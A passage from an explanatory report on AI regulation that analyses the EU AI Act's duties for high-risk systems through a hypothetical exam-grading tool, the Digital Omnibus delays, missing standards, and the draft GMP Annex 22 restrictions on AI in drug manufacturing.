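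A lender can ask for this help in its purchase contract. It could require the vendor to keep old versions of the model working for as long as applicants can challenge a decision, to record the comparison group behind each set of reasons, and to let the lender's validators run the model as often as they need. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It would then be legally responsible for the accuracy of notices that it sends but cannot check.

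## The EU AI Act: duties that depend on the use

In 2019, the European expert group advised that controls on an AI system should depend on its context and on the harm an error could do. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, made this principle binding. Its duties depend on how a system is used, and mostly not on how hard the model is to explain. A company that grades exams with a small decision tree learned from data must keep the same kinds of records as one that uses a large neural network. The Act allows black-box models in high-risk uses if they come with documentation, logs and instructions, but it lets the provider decide much of what these contain. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses until at least December 2027.

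### How the Act classifies systems

The Act bans a few uses, such as inferring students' emotions at school, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes many others as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these by area, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

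For some other systems, the Act requires only transparency. Chatbot providers, for example, must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the code of practice covers. The Act imposes almost no duties for most remaining systems.

Annex III covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, so a tool that grades exams is normally high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that compares a teacher's finished marks with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. If the same model proposed marks in one product and checked them in another, only the first product would be high-risk.

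The provider decides whether the exception applies, much as employers in New York decide whether their hiring tools fall under the city's audit law. But a provider that claims the European exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so outsiders can find out about the claim. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, shortened the database entry. The entry still identifies the exception but no longer summarises the provider's reasons, so authorities have to request them. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

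### What an exam-grading tool would owe

Suppose a company sells a tool that uses a language model to propose grades for essays in a school-leaving exam. A state exam board buys it, and human examiners confirm the grades. The company is the provider and the board is the deployer.

The company's first duty is technical documentation. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires the company to write this before selling the tool, keep it up to date and use it to show authorities that the tool complies. Under *Annex IV*, the file must include the main design choices, what the tool optimises for, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. It must also include signed and dated test reports and accuracy figures for particular groups of people. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form. An investigator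 could learn from the file that the company trained the tool only on essays from selective schools. The file must describe the system's "general logic", but the company does not have to be able to explain an individual grade.

*Article 12* of the Act requires every high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The amount of traceability, however, only has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The accompanying definition ties this purpose to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

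The logs have to cover events relevant to three tasks: identifying risks and major modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer in use. These tasks don't include reconstructing one student's grade, so the company could argue that a record of versions, faults and overall grade patterns is enough. A student whose scanned essay had lost a page could not then use the log to show what text the model received.

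Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a police system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They do not have to record inputs that produced no match, so a log that met only the minimum would not help anyone investigate why the system missed a wanted person.

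The instructions for use are the Act's version of a statement of limitations. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must include information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable", and performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the exam tool has no feature that helps to explain a grade, the company may have no explanatory information to include.

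Article 13 does require more generally that the system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Regulators could read this strictly, as requiring reasons for each grade, or leniently, as requiring only a guide to what the scores mean.

The condition on group performance could matter just as much. In this invented test, the tool does worse on essays by students writing in a second language:

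| | Essays | Wrong grades | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 8,500 | 340 | 4% |
| Second language | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| All | 10,000 | 520 | 5.2% |

Under Annex IV, the 12% belongs in the technical file. The board doesn't receive that file, and the instructions it receives might give only the 5.2% if the company thought a breakdown inappropriate. The board would have a good argument against this omission, because writing in a second language is a known circumstance that affects accuracy, but it would first have to suspect a problem. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, which the provider proposes.

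Article 14 covers human oversight. The company has to design the tool so that examiners can understand its limits, interpret its grades, override them and stop the tool. The design also has to help examiners stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, the board has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many essays examiners should re-mark. If they re-marked a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 essays, they could expect to find about 26 of the 520 wrong grades. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

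Articles 19 and 26 require the company and the board to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The company must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A student who questioned a July 2028 grade the following March might find that the log was gone, although the technical documentation would still be available. The board could avoid this by keeping logs until every appeal is over, and it has reason to, because the retention period must suit the tool's purpose.

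The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the student's own right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects someone, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The board might explain that the tool proposed a grade, an examiner confirmed it, and the essay lost most of its marks for structure.

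This right is wider in one respect than the data protection right that the EU Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: it still applies when a person makes the final decision. But it does not clearly entitle the student to know why the model judged the structure to be poor. The board may be unable to find out, because it has to explain its decision even if the company has told it nothing about how the model reaches a grade. A lender that buys a credit score is in much the same position.

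A shop could use the same language model to recommend products and have almost none of these duties. The provider would need no technical file, logs, accuracy figures or oversight plan, and a customer who got odd suggestions would have no right to an explanation under the Act. The shop would still have to support its staff's understanding of AI, though under the Digital Omnibus it need not guarantee any particular level. Other laws can require more. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments and yearly independent audits if the recommender belongs to a marketplace with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas the exam tool faces no compulsory outside audit.

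### Who checks compliance

The exam company checks its own tool, and no outsider has to examine it before the board uses it. Under Article 43, the company compares its documentation and quality management with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the tool conforms. It then attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, and registers the tool.

Providers assess their own systems in every area in Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products, unless they have fully applied recognised standards. Products in Annex I follow the procedures in their own laws, which often involve a notified body. New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but the auditor calculates only a few ratios. The file required by the EU Act covers far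 more, but the provider may be the only one to judge whether it is good enough before a sale.

Authorities can investigate later, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The national authority would normally supervise the exam tool. If one company developed both the tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that company instead. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, make a company preserve documents and order access to a system. It can also order a company to explain a system, but the company can only give the explanations it has.

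Responsibility is harder to allocate when someone repurposes a general chatbot. A school that adapted one to grade exams could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties above. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It could do this with a sentence in the terms of use, leaving the school responsible for a model it has no means of documenting.

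### Postponed duties and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, including exam grading, and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) reports that the substance of Annex III did not change. The wording of Articles 12, 13 and 86 also did not change.

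According to the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, under Article 86, so on the dates alone it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, so an exam board could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a student could not count on winning that argument.

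A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company could therefore sell its exam tool to private schools in November 2027 and have none of these duties until it significantly redesigned the tool. The exemption is less valuable for language models because they change often, but it is unclear whether retraining one on new essays would count as a significant design change.

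The Omnibus gives late technical standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. In 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on logging alone. In July 2026, lawmakers still described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to ensure that support was ready in time. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the exam company has to comply.

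Where no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires a provider to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The exam company would have to decide for itself what an appropriate log contains and certify that its log complies, and it would bear the risk that an authority later disagreed.

### Too heavy or too vague?

Many companies consider the duties excessive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Union partly accepted the complaint and conceded in the preamble to the Omnibus that the burden had been "heavier than expected". Compliance is a real expense for a small company, which needs test data, legal advice and staff to maintain the file. But some of that work is hard to call excessive. A company whose system proposes grades for thousands of students should know the system's error rate and where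 its training essays came from, whatever the law requires.

Others think the Act gives people too little. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers effectively challenge a decision. By that standard, "an examiner confirmed the proposed grade" would be a poor explanation, because it gives the student nothing to dispute. An AlgoSoc opinion article predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with data protection law.

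The objection about overlap is weak in cases like the exam board's, where a person makes the final decision. The objection about scope is more serious. BEUC lists housing among the areas where hidden algorithms affect consumers, but a private landlord's use of AI to choose tenants falls outside Annex III unless the tool also assesses the tenants' creditworthiness.

The vague wording means that the exam company cannot tell in advance whether its log is sufficient, and it is hard for the student to prove that the log falls short. Article 12 already lists fields for remote biometric identification, so lawmakers could also have required exam logs to record the text the model received, the model's version, the grade it proposed, the final grade and the examiner. Such a list would be easy for the company to follow. Because a fixed list can become outdated, there is good reason to put it in a standard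 that experts can revise, but that standard does not exist yet and so cannot help the student.

### Annex 22: keeping some models out

Drug regulators have proposed a stricter approach, under which manufacturers should not use certain kinds of model for critical tasks. The proposal, Annex 22, would be added to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the quality rules that inspectors apply to drug factories. The AI Act's high-risk duties would usually not apply to such a model, because the Act does not list medicines among the products in Annex I or drug manufacturing among the uses in Annex III.

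The Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of drug inspectorates, released a draft *Annex 22* for joint consultation in July 2025. It covers AI in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models used there should be static, meaning they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft therefore excludes continuously learning models, generative AI and large language models from these applications. In less critical work, qualified staff should make sure that a generative model's outputs are suitable.

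The European draft makes repeatability a condition of use, whereas Singapore's 2020 framework only suggested documenting it. The draft does not require a readable model, so a frozen neural network that inspects vials for cracks could still qualify.

| | AI Act, high-risk system | Draft Annex 22, critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted models | No type excluded | Static and deterministic only |
| Accuracy | "Appropriate" level | At least as good as the process the model replaces |
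| Explaining outputs | Relevant information "where applicable" | Record and review the features behind test results |
| Low confidence | No specific rule | Consider marking the result "undecided" |
| Changes | New assessment after a substantial modification | Evaluate every change, and justify any decision not to retest |

The most useful difference is that the draft requires a model to be at least as accurate as the people it replaces. If human inspectors catch 96% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 96%, so the manufacturer has to measure the inspectors first. The exam board has no such duty, so it could replace examiners with a tool without knowing whether the tool makes more mistakes than they do. The draft also keeps test data away from the people who train the model, which makes it harder to get a good test result by training on the answers.

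The draft's rule on explanations is less convincing. It recommends techniques such as Shapley values and heat maps to show what influenced a model in testing, despite their known weaknesses. A heat map might help a reviewer notice that a model was reacting to a scratch on the camera lens, but a sensible-looking map would be weak evidence that the model was examining the glass correctly.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure that this kind of review would easily miss. A drug company used AI to rate the risk of deviations (departures from its normal procedures). Its quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that no deviation at one packaging site had been rated high-risk. The model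 had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low or medium ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing, even to some deviations that should have been rated high-risk.

Two provisions in the draft could have caught this earlier. Under these, manufacturers should divide their test data into relevant subgroups, such as sites, and monitor whether new inputs still resemble those the model was tested for. The exam board could have the same problem if its tool undermarked one region's essays by a plausible amount, because examiners who looked at one essay at a time might approve every grade.

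Annex 22 is not yet final. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* (2026) reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that many commenters objected to banning particular technologies. They would prefer rules that depend on the intended use and how critical it is, which is closer to the AI Act's approach. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions for experts, including what evidence would show that safeguards reliably contain a model's errors, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

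In February 2026, the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. By June, it planned to publish in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). The 2025 draft was still the current text in early November, so manufacturers cannot yet know whether the final version will exclude language models from critical work or allow them under conditions.
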